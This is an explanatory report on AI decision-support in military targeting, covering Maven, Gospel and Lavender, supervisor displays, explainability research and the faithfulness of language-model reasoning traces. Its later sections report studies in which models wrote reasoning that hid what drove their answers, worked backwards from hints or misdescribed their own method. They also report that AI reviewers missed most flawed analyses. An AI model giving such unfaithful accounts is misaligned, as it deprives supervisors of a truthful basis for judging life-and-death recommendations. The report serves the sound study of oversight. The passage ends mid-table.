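# Showing Human Supervisors the Reasoning of Military AI Systems in Real Time

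## How AI enters targeting decisions and who supervises them

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose people or objects to attack, match a weapon to each one and check the result afterwards. Computers have helped with this for decades. Since about 2017, some armed forces have added artificial intelligence (AI) software that learns from data. It can pick out vehicles in drone video, estimate from phone records whether someone belongs to an armed group, or draft options for a strike. Most of this software is used as a *decision-support system*, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. The system's *authorised supervisors* are the operators, commanders and legal advisers with the authority and clearance to review, change or stop what it does.

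Suppose a targeting system marks a building on a commander's screen with 92% confidence. The commander can accept or reject the recommendation, but cannot tell from the screen whether it is based on a satellite image from this morning or a database entry from years ago. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), an analysis of bills before the US Congress, people may receive target recommendations without understanding how the software generated them. This makes it harder to judge the output before a strike and to reconstruct the decision afterwards. Proposals for such systems to show their reasoning as they operate are mainly meant to help people judge the output before the strike, when someone can still stop it.

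### The targeting cycle

Each armed force describes the targeting process a little differently. US Army doctrine has four steps (decide, detect, deliver, assess) and the American joint model has six (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), as Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, explains for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several national doctrines into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the effect. Later phases can lead back to earlier ones, and phases sometimes happen at the same time, but the process is easiest to understand by following a single target through them in order.

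Commanders first set objectives, a step in which AI has so far done little apart from wargaming. Intelligence staff then collect drone video, satellite images, intercepted communications, phone locations and written reports, far more than they could look at. Software sorts this material, links reports about the same object and flags what seems important. This sorting already shapes the decision, because an analyst may never look at what the software didn't flag.

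The sorted material leads to *target nominations*, which are proposals to consider a particular object or person for attack. Image-recognition software may have found a launcher under trees, or a program may have found that someone's daily movements and contacts resemble those of suspected fighters. Blanchard and Bruun describe some target lists as being made through such comparisons with suspected fighters. Software can also rank the nominations, and the ranking influences which ones people examine first.

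People then vet the nomination. They check that the intelligence supports it and that an attack would comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most:

- *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
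- *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- *Precautions in attack* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

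AI can contribute to vetting by, for example, estimating civilian casualties or mapping nearby hospitals and power lines. Deciding whether the expected harm is "excessive" still requires a judgement that an estimate cannot provide.

A commander with the authority to order the strike must approve it. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical example of this stage in a system that uses the most capable AI models. An analyst picks a target from a ranked list that gives each entry's confidence level, sources and estimated civilian harm. The software pairs available aircraft or other platforms with suitable munitions. When the analyst learns that the target is about to move, they ask for options that use only what is already in position. The new option has a larger blast radius, so the software revises its estimate of harm. The analyst, the commander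 and a military lawyer must weigh the target's escape against the added risk to civilians, and they choose only from options the software generated.

During the strike, software may track the target or report which weapons are available. It may also write and send the formatted orders to the firing unit. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists this automation of orders among six functions that define an AI decision-support system. The other five are taking in data of all kinds, generating information suited to each user, letting users build their own displays, sharing one body of knowledge, and connecting directly to existing systems. After the strike, image analysis can help estimate the damage, and the results inform the next round of target nominations.

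*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate from earlier research that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. If that is roughly right, most of the judgements a commander relies on are made several steps before approval, and a display that explained only the final recommendation would leave them out.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

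An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A *semi-autonomous* weapon, as US policy defines it, engages only targets that an operator has selected, as when a missile homes in on a ship its operator chose. A decision-support system does not engage targets itself.

Errors lead to harm differently in the two kinds of system. Blanchard and Bruun point out that when an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, the attack follows directly unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same error, a person must first believe the output and act on it. Safety measures for autonomous weapons have therefore concentrated on limits set in advance (types of target, area, duration) and on ways to stop the weapon. The safety of decision support depends on whether users can challenge,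 correct or disregard a wrong output.

The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons moves in practice. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. The boundary can also shift without a change of mode. If staff approve whatever the software nominates, human approval is a formal step with very little effect, which is why Blanchard and Bruun worry about the user who becomes a "passive approver". US policy still follows the formal distinction. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, covers semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons but not decision support, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways note.

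### The models inside the software

Older decision-support software follows rules that people wrote. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from variables such as fuel and speed. The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone can check the formula. Newer systems instead contain models that learn from examples. Three kinds of these models are common in targeting.

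*Image-recognition models* assign labels such as "tank" or "truck" to pictures or video, usually with a confidence score. *Scoring models* combine many records about a person or place into one number. An early American example, the National Security Agency's Skynet program, reportedly analysed phone metadata from Pakistan and scored people by how closely their travel and contacts fitted the pattern of a terrorist courier. *Language models*, the technology behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text and can summarise reports, answer questions and draft courses of action. Many also write out steps before or alongside an answer. This text, called a *reasoning trace*, may not reflect how the model actually produced the answer.

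Image-recognition and language models are now almost always large neural networks, and scoring models often are. A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, using stored values called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which can number in the billions, until the outputs match the examples. Nobody writes a rule for "tank", and usually no single weight corresponds to a turret or a gun barrel, because what the network has learned is spread across many weights. An engineer can print out every multiplication that produced a label and still not know whether the network responded to the vehicle, its shadow or the ground around it. This "black box" problem also makes it hard to predict which unfamiliar scenes will mislead the model.

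Some specialists would keep AI methods that cannot justify their outputs out of targeting. Crifasi describes a study in the *Naval Engineers Journal* that examined AI methods for the steps of an attack and rejected two, random forests and generative adversarial networks, because they could not justify their targeting solutions. Crifasi considers this a legal obstacle as well as a technical one, since commanders are personally accountable for military necessity and proportionality. Requiring such justification strictly would exclude most of the AI that armed forces are now buying. No transparent method comes close to a neural network at interpreting video or free text, so the practical debate is about how much of a network's workings anyone can recover and show.

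### Maven Smart System

The best-documented system comes from Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in April 2017 to run image recognition on drone video from the Middle East. Military intelligence units were using the software against the Islamic State before the end of that year, and by 2019 the department had more than four million hours of video. Google worked on the project but let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018. Commanders see the results through Maven Smart System, an interface that is now a product of the data-analysis company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video, infrared sensors and location data on one screen. In the press accounts that Nadibaidze and colleagues summarise, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark no-strike zones.

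In early tests, the software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security. Those figures are now dated. In May 2024 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helps to manage Maven, said that the agency's models "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. This official assurance covers performance in general, so a supervisor cannot use it to judge how well the models identify a particular object in particular weather. The early figures also don't show how often the software mistook something else, such as a tractor, for a tank, which is the error that matters most for civilians.

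The system spread quickly anyway. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, with poor results. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that by 2022, 20 people there did targeting work that had required 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. A five-year contract then opened the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said at an event that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. At the same event, the department's chief AI officer credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran.

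In October the Marine Corps made Maven available to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The chief AI officer says Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" other data analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Because so much work is done in one program, a flaw in it can affect many headquarters, and so could an improvement in what it shows.

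By 2026 language models were part of the system too. The firmest evidence is a sworn declaration, submitted in a lawsuit in June, in which the chief AI officer stated that a government version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to Maven workflows during the Iran war, in which US forces deployed over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. "Contributed to workflows" could mean anything from summarising reports to ranking targets. The evidence for the role of Claude, Anthropic's model, comes from press reports. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe it as reportedly integrated into Maven, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was used in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

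Anthropic and the Pentagon then publicly disputed the company's part in this work. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post based on the court's opinion. Anthropic held that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Hegseth's side argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations.

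A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has since asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Accounts of Claude inside Maven therefore describe early 2026 and may no longer hold.

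### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's systems drew wide attention during the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel suggests buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender deals with individuals. A third system, Where's Daddy, reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a person on a target list enters his home.

The Israeli military acknowledges using AI tools to identify targets. It says that Gospel extracts intelligence quickly and recommends targets to researchers, and that operational and legal teams then examine those targets. In June 2024 it described Gospel and Lavender as "merely tools" that help analysts cross-reference existing sources, and said that human analysts always identify the targets. By its own figures, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war.

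Reporting on Lavender comes mainly from *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, whose journalists interviewed Israeli military insiders. They reported that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched surveillance data on Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants for similar characteristics, and scored people from 1 to 100 on the likelihood that they were active in an armed wing. Intelligence staff reportedly checked samples of the list for the first two weeks. Once a check had found 90% accuracy, they reportedly stopped and treated the list as an order, looking only very briefly at each name. If that figure is right, one in ten people on the list did not belong there, and a reviewer who sees only a score cannot tell which ones.

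Nadibaidze and colleagues compare the two accounts but caution that they could not verify either. They also cite an analyst's suggestion that the military intended Lavender as a repository for looking up persons of interest, but that staff may have used it to validate targets. On that reading, both accounts could be partly true of the same software, because some staff would have treated a score as a lead to follow up and others as confirmation of a target.

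### Who the supervisors are

Titles and powers vary between armed forces, but the people who can check or stop a nomination fall roughly into five roles.

| Supervisor | What this person can decide |
|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Whether the evidence supports the software's label or score; whether to nominate the target, ask for more collection or drop it |
| Targeting officer | Which nominations go forward, in what order, and which strike options the commander sees |
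| Legal adviser | Whether to advise that the attack would be lawful, and on what conditions; the adviser does not normally order or forbid the strike |
| Commander | Whether to approve, refuse, delay or restrict the attack; the commander answers for the decision |
| Weapon operator | Whether to fire or abort; with an autonomous weapon, whether to override it or switch it off, where the design and communications allow |

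Other people shape the outcome before any of these five see it, by choosing which types of object the model will recognise or the score above which a person becomes a candidate for attack. They may make these choices long before the operation.

Military writers often describe a supervisor as "in the loop" (the system waits for a human decision) or "on the loop" (the system proceeds unless a human intervenes). Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that neither position guarantees the quality of human involvement. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, promised in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His promise covers the last two rows of the table, but a wrong label is easiest to catch at the stage in the first row, where an analyst can still open the original image. The commander who has the power to refuse usually sees only what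 earlier stages have passed on.

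## What a targeting system could show its supervisors during operation

In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a human rights commission of the US Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Supplying the information is complicated because "showing the reasoning" can mean at least six different things, each of which exposes different errors.

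An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A decision-support system nominates a two-storey building at the edge of a town as an ammunition depot, with a score of 92%. It has used three pieces of evidence:

- a database entry that lists the building as a military depot
- a satellite image from yesterday morning, in which an image-recognition model labelled four vehicles outside as military trucks
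- two intercepted messages from the past week about deliveries to "the store"

The satellite image also shows a wall between the building and the barracks next door, a new street entrance with an awning, and about thirty people queuing there. The building may now be a clinic. A commander whose screen shows only a map marker, the words "ammunition depot" and the score would not know any of this.

### Where the evidence came from and how old it is

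Each piece of evidence can carry its *provenance*, meaning where it came from, when it was collected and how people or software have processed it since. Most of this information comes from labels that sensors and staff attach when they collect the data. It is lost unless every program that later handles the data keeps the labels.

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes a common way to organise such material, in which the system keeps one record for each person, place or thing and collects everything known about it there. The record mixes what Pfaff calls foundational data, such as maps and strategic intelligence, which changes slowly and serves as a common reference, with situational data, which arrives continuously from sensors and operators. The depot entry is foundational data, and once the software has merged it with yesterday's image, the two can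 look equally current.

If the screen showed provenance, the supervisor would notice that nobody had confirmed the depot in nine years. But the display has to give the date of that last confirmation. If a technician moved the database to a new server last month, the record may carry last month's date as its latest update. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) want commanders to ask how a system's data is collected and how often it is updated. Commanders need to know when the individual record was updated, as well as how often the database is. Even a correct date doesn't show whether the entry was right nine years ago.

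### What the software detected

The image-recognition model adds boxes, labels and confidence scores. People can check these more directly than most AI outputs. Pfaff points out that if a model labels something a tank, an operator can review the sensor data to see whether it is one. In the example, the supervisor opens the image at full resolution and finds that two of the four "military trucks" are white delivery vans.

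The boxes can also mislead. A score of 85% on a truck applies only to the truck and doesn't measure how likely the building is to hold ammunition. The model can mark only what its developers gave it labels for. If it has labels for vehicles and weapons but none for queues or awnings, the best evidence of civilian use has no box around it, and a supervisor who checks only the boxes will miss it.

A score also does not show whether the model suits the place where it is used. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston might not work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. A display could include the model's test results for similar towns and weather, or state that nobody has run such tests.

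### How the evidence led to the conclusion

The system calculated the 92% from a database entry, four vehicles and two messages. If the software follows written rules, it can list the rules it applied. Early AI systems worked this way and could print a trace of their steps, but Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that these traces fell short of what users needed, because summarizing a system's inner workings is not enough to explain them.

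A learned model has no list of rules to show supervisors, but engineers can change its input and see how its output changes. A team at Charles River Analytics, a US research company, developed a method that removes and restores concepts a user would recognise and measures the effect on the model's output. A language model can also provide a reasoning trace, though the trace may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

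Suppose the targeting system reruns the nomination without each piece of evidence in turn. Without the satellite image, the score falls from 92% to 88%. Without the database entry, it falls to 35%. The supervisor asks why such an old record matters so much and finds that the software has in effect counted it twice. Neither message gave an address, and the software linked them to this building because the database already listed it as a store. The evidence is therefore closer to one old source and some vehicles than to three independent sources.

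Reruns show how much a score depends on an input, but not whether it should. If someone had confirmed the depot last week, it would have been sensible to rely heavily on the entry.

### Evidence against it, and other explanations

Software that searches for depots won't look for clinics unless its designers make it. To show the case against a nomination, the system needs an extra step, such as scoring several descriptions of the same building or running a second program that looks for objections. One precedent is REASON, a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency. Probasco and colleagues describe it as intended to evaluate and challenge intelligence analysts' conclusions.

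For the building, the display might list three possibilities: a working depot, an abandoned depot, and a clinic or other civilian service. The queue, the awning and the new wall support the third possibility. The two real trucks are consistent with all three, because the barracks next door uses the same road. The display could also show earlier human decisions, such as an analyst at another headquarters rejecting the same nomination three weeks ago.

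In this case the comparison would probably do more than any other part of the display to prevent the mistake, because it directs the supervisor to the part of the image that has no boxes. But it works only if someone has put "clinic" on the list. And if the program displays objections to every nomination, good or bad, staff may learn to skip them.

### Gaps and uncertainty

Some uncertainty would remain however much data the system had. Probasco and colleagues compare it to tossing a coin. Many tosses can establish that heads comes up half the time, but the next result is still unknown. Uncertainty about who will be inside the building at the moment of a strike is partly of this kind.

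Other uncertainty comes from things nobody has checked. In the example, cloud covered the building on three of the last five satellite passes, no sensor has observed it at night, and nobody has asked aid organisations whether they use it. Software can list these gaps by comparing the data it has with the data it should have for that type of target. The supervisor can then delay approval and ask for another satellite pass. A supervisor who saw only a score of 92% would not know that another pass would help. Pfaff also warns that AI can distort a staff's understanding if people treat a probability as a certainty.

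The list will contain only the gaps that its designers anticipated. If they never thought of aid organisations, the list won't show that aid organisations are missing.

### Which steps a person took

A nomination to strike a building may reach the commander with the status "validated". That could mean that an analyst studied the building, or only that a program found that every field of the form was filled in. An activity log can show which happened by recording which person or program performed each step.

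Here the log shows that software linked the messages to the building and calculated the score. An analyst opened the satellite image for eleven seconds and confirmed the vehicles. Nobody confirmed what the building was for. Each person may have assumed that someone else had, which is an easy mistake when several teams work on one file. The log cannot show how carefully the analyst examined the image.

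### The agent transparency model

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida proposed a simpler scheme more than a decade ago. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out what an operator needs to know about an *agent*, meaning a robot or program that plans and acts with some independence. They started from a psychological theory of situation awareness, in which a person notices the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next. Their model has three corresponding levels:

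- *Level 1* covers what the agent is doing: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- *Level 2* covers why: its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account.
- *Level 3* covers what it expects to happen: the likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty of those predictions.

For the building, Level 1 would show the nomination and a proposed strike by a particular aircraft. Level 2 would show the database entry, the vehicles, the messages and their influence on the score. Level 3 might show an 85% chance of destroying the contents and a forecast of no more than two civilian casualties.

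Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome (Levels 1 and 3). That seems reasonable for a robot choosing a route, and their examples are a robotic squad member and a planner for several unmanned vehicles. Omitting Level 2 would be dangerous in the case of the building, because it would remove the evidence that could expose the mistake. Level 3 makes the mistake harder to see, because the casualty estimate assumes that the building is a depot. The model also attaches uncertainty to the agent's predictions, but the main uncertainty here is what the building is now. A targeting display based on the model would therefore also need to show where the evidence came from and any doubts about it.

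In Chen and colleagues' model, better information should make an operator trust an unreliable system less. This avoids the common misunderstanding that transparency is meant to raise trust. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that every addition to the screen gives the operator more to read. To offset some of this extra work, they propose having the software do calculations for the operator and combine the results in simple graphics.

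Later work extended the model to two-way communication between person and agent, as *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) still use the model in *Meaningful Human Command*, where they connect it to the shared understanding that armed forces expect between commanders and subordinates.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

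The "why" level is hardest to supply when the agent contains a neural network. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the US military, announced a programme on this problem in 2016. The research ran from May 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the public toolkit that collects the programme's results.

Gunning and Aha write that DARPA wanted AI that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage." They had in mind an intelligence analyst who must decide which of the software's recommendations to pursue, knowing that many are false alarms, and an operator who sends out autonomous vehicles and has to know when to rely on them. Both should be able to find out why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it and how to correct it.

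The programme pursued three technical strategies:

- *Deep explanation* changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or trains a second network to generate explanations of the original one.
- *Interpretable models* replace the network with something that has a structure people can follow, such as a list of rules or a model of causes and effects.
- *Model induction* treats the system as a black box, observes how its outputs respond to different inputs, and builds a simpler model that approximates its behaviour.

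A well-known chart in DARPA's presentations showed the most accurate methods as the least explainable. Gunning and Aha call the chart "notional", so it illustrates a supposed trade-off without measuring it.

Eleven teams built systems, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as the independent evaluator. The evaluation plan compared people who received full explanations, partial explanations or none from a system, and included an ordinary system as a baseline. This was a demanding standard because explanations had to help people do the task, and being liked was not enough.

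DARPA's Matt Turek summarised the results in a slide presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. About 12,700 people took part in the studies, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, but the effort of interpreting them could worsen performance.

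The teams also produced working tools, including guided zoom, which compares the parts of an image that led to a network's decision with the evidence the network used in training. Guided zoom raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% on a test set of similar aircraft types. Another tool helped people detect networks that an attacker had secretly altered to make errors whenever a particular trigger appeared.

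These methods were for examining individual models, and a targeting display has to show more than that. Guided zoom might have revealed that the network labelled a van as a truck because of its shadow, but not that the database entry was nine years old. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, suggests that interest in explanation then faded as the arrival of ChatGPT and similar systems led developers to build first and leave explanation for later.

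### Before approval, during the strike and afterwards

Before approval, the supervisor has to decide whether the building is a lawful target, and any of the six kinds of information could change the answer. Once an aircraft is on its way, the supervisor mainly needs to know what has changed. A live display might show the aircraft's position, the last moment someone can call off the strike, and new observations, such as a bus stopping at the street entrance.

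*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a live display for supervising several civilian search-and-rescue drones. When a drone reacts to something, a short notice beside its icon shows what happened and how the drone is responding, for example that it has detected mist and so is flying lower and slower. A larger box shows the video frames behind the decision, so the operator can check them without searching the screen. If a drone needs a person to take over, an icon blinks.

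The larger box opens only when the drone's confidence falls below a set level, to save attention. Short notices did help people follow two events at once, but this rule would work poorly for targeting. Supervisors would get no detailed explanation for the building at 92% confidence, even though confident mistakes most need one. It would be better to open the box when sources disagree or something has changed since approval.

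Nobody approves each target an autonomous weapon attacks. Any explanation in advance therefore has to cover the limits set on the weapon, so that a commander can decide whether to activate it. After that, the operator needs live status information to have any chance of stopping a particular attack. Hepworth and colleagues note that this chance is meaningful only if the operator has time to understand the information and decide. They also point out that an enemy can disrupt the communications link, in which case the operator may see nothing.

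After a strike, investigators need to know what the commander saw. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the congressional hearing that small changes in input can substantially change the output of statistical AI, and that more complex systems can make it difficult to reconstruct how a recommendation came about. Suppose an analyst corrects the database the day after the building is hit, and investigators then rerun the nomination and get 35%. It would look as though the commander ignored a low score. To avoid this, the system has to save the original data, the model version and what the screen showed at the time. An explanation that software generates a week later is a new output, so it can't replace that record.

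### What systems in use are known to display

Most public information is about Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reporting that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user can select a detected target, view nearby weapons and aircraft, and compare the options by measures such as time to strike.

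During the war with Iran, Maven also drew on radar signals and intercepted communications. It identified the best-placed unit for a strike and generated plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes a video in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer shows that users can switch types of data on and off, then moves a detection into the targeting process with "left click, right click, left click".

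These accounts describe Chen and colleagues' Level 1 in some detail and parts of their Level 3. Users can see something of the sources by switching data types on and off. The accounts don't establish whether users can see when someone last verified a record, which evidence contradicts a label or which alternatives the software considered. Maven may show all of this on screens the Pentagon hasn't made public. But with 179 sources in one picture, a user could hardly work out a record's age unless the display showed it.

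Other products are even harder to assess. Probasco and colleagues reviewed decision-support tools from American, French and Chinese companies, largely through marketing material and public statements, and acknowledged that they had no exact information about how each tool works internally.

The screen space available for explanations may also be shrinking. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's platform can run automatically until a person approves the target, and that the system then completes the connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave that approval over a phone or tablet link. A phone screen has room for a map, a label and a button, but an explanation of the evidence would leave less room for them.

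## Whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful

A language model can quickly write a sentence or two of explanation, short enough to fit on a phone screen. The supposed depot's score depends mostly on the nine-year-old database entry and barely on the trucks. The model might still write, "Four military trucks outside and two recent messages about deliveries point to an active ammunition depot." A supervisor would find all of this in the file, but the explanation leaves out the database entry.

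An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the system's output. Faithfulness is different from how convincing the explanation is. It is also different from the accuracy of the answer, because a model can give a right answer and misdescribe how it got there. Unfaithfulness is most serious in reasoning traces, because they look like a record of how the model reached its answer.

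### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes text one token at a time, and a token is usually a word or part of a word. For each token, the model calculates what is likely to come next, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. It writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, in the same way, and the trace then becomes part of the input it uses to generate the answer.

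A model's written reasoning can store intermediate results. This helps because the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it writes anything. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) shows this limit with a puzzle in which four lettered items in four boxes swap places several times. When models had to give the final arrangement at once, even the capable ones did no better than guessing after four or more swaps. When they wrote down the arrangement after each swap, the largest model, with 14 billion weights, solved nearly every puzzle with 24 swaps.

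On other questions, much of what determines the answer is settled before the model writes its first step. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each step of their solutions to maths problems and counted how often they still reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, a step that proposed checking the setup did not change the chance of reaching the final answer. A later step, worded almost the same way, uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Switching on one model's extended reasoning mode raised its accuracy, mainly because more of its responses were already likely to end correctly from the first step.

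A trace can also justify an answer that the model got some other way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

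A single reasoning trace can contain some steps that determine the model's answer and others that only justify it. In a strike plan, the written arithmetic about fuel and flight time may determine which aircraft the model recommends, while the paragraph on why the building is a depot may only defend a label the model had already taken from the database entry.

### What counts as faithful

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four requirements:

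- *Causal relevance:* the written steps matter to the answer. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence:* the conclusion really follows from the written reasoning and not from some other factor.
- *Completeness:* the trace includes every important cause of the answer.
- *Soundness:* the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as logic or law.

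The sentence about the trucks fails on completeness, and probably on causal relevance too. Soundness fits less well with the other three criteria, since a model that reasons badly could still describe its reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat soundness as a strict requirement. A faithful account of bad reasoning would be very useful to a supervisor because it would expose the mistake.

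A complete explanation names the causes that made a difference and correctly describes how they worked together, but it need not list billions of multiplications. A model's explanation of even simple arithmetic can fail this standard. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, part of its internal calculation looked up the approximate sum of numbers about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had used the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

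Faithfulness is easy to confuse with two other properties. One is whether a trace helps a reader *predict* what the model would do in a slightly different case, such as if the trucks were gone. The other is whether it helps a reader *detect* a particular problem, such as a wrong conclusion. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show how poorly reviewers can detect problems even when they have access to the reasoning. They had a jury of three AI models review other models' analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The jury received the code, the trace, the final answer and even a reference answer.

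The jury still did worse than a rule that labelled every analysis "correct". For one model's analyses, it chose the right label 42% of the time, against 53% for the rule. Across three models' analyses, it marked only 4 of the 34 wrong ones as incorrect. When Li and colleagues required it to quote evidence from the code, it accepted almost none of the analyses. A human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the task was difficult but possible. A second AI model that checks the first one's reasoning is therefore not a safeguard until someone has measured how many errors it catches.

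### The cue test

The best-known test of faithfulness gives a model a hint and checks whether the trace mentions it when the hint changes the answer. Researchers first record the model's answers to a set of multiple-choice questions. They then ask the same questions with a hint, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C", and keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the trace mentions the hint.

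Suppose researchers ask 200 questions and the hint changes 80 answers. If 30 of those 80 traces mention the hint, the score is 30/80, or 37.5%. In the other 50 cases, the trace gives different reasons for an answer the hint caused. The score excludes the 120 questions where the hint didn't change the answer, so it doesn't measure how easily hints sway the model.

Turpin and colleagues made the problem of unfaithful reasoning widely known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% when it led to wrong answers. The written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

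Those models weren't trained to reason at length. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used six kinds of hint to test two models with that training. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of the relevant cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The higher scores may not mean that models have become more faithful, because DeepSeek-R1 also rose, from 39% in the earlier test to 74.8%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counted as a mention and possible updates to the model explain the difference. A second method of classifying the same cases also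 gave a higher overall rate, 82.6%. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

The differences between hints within Young's study are more informative:

| Hint | Share of changed answers whose trace acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
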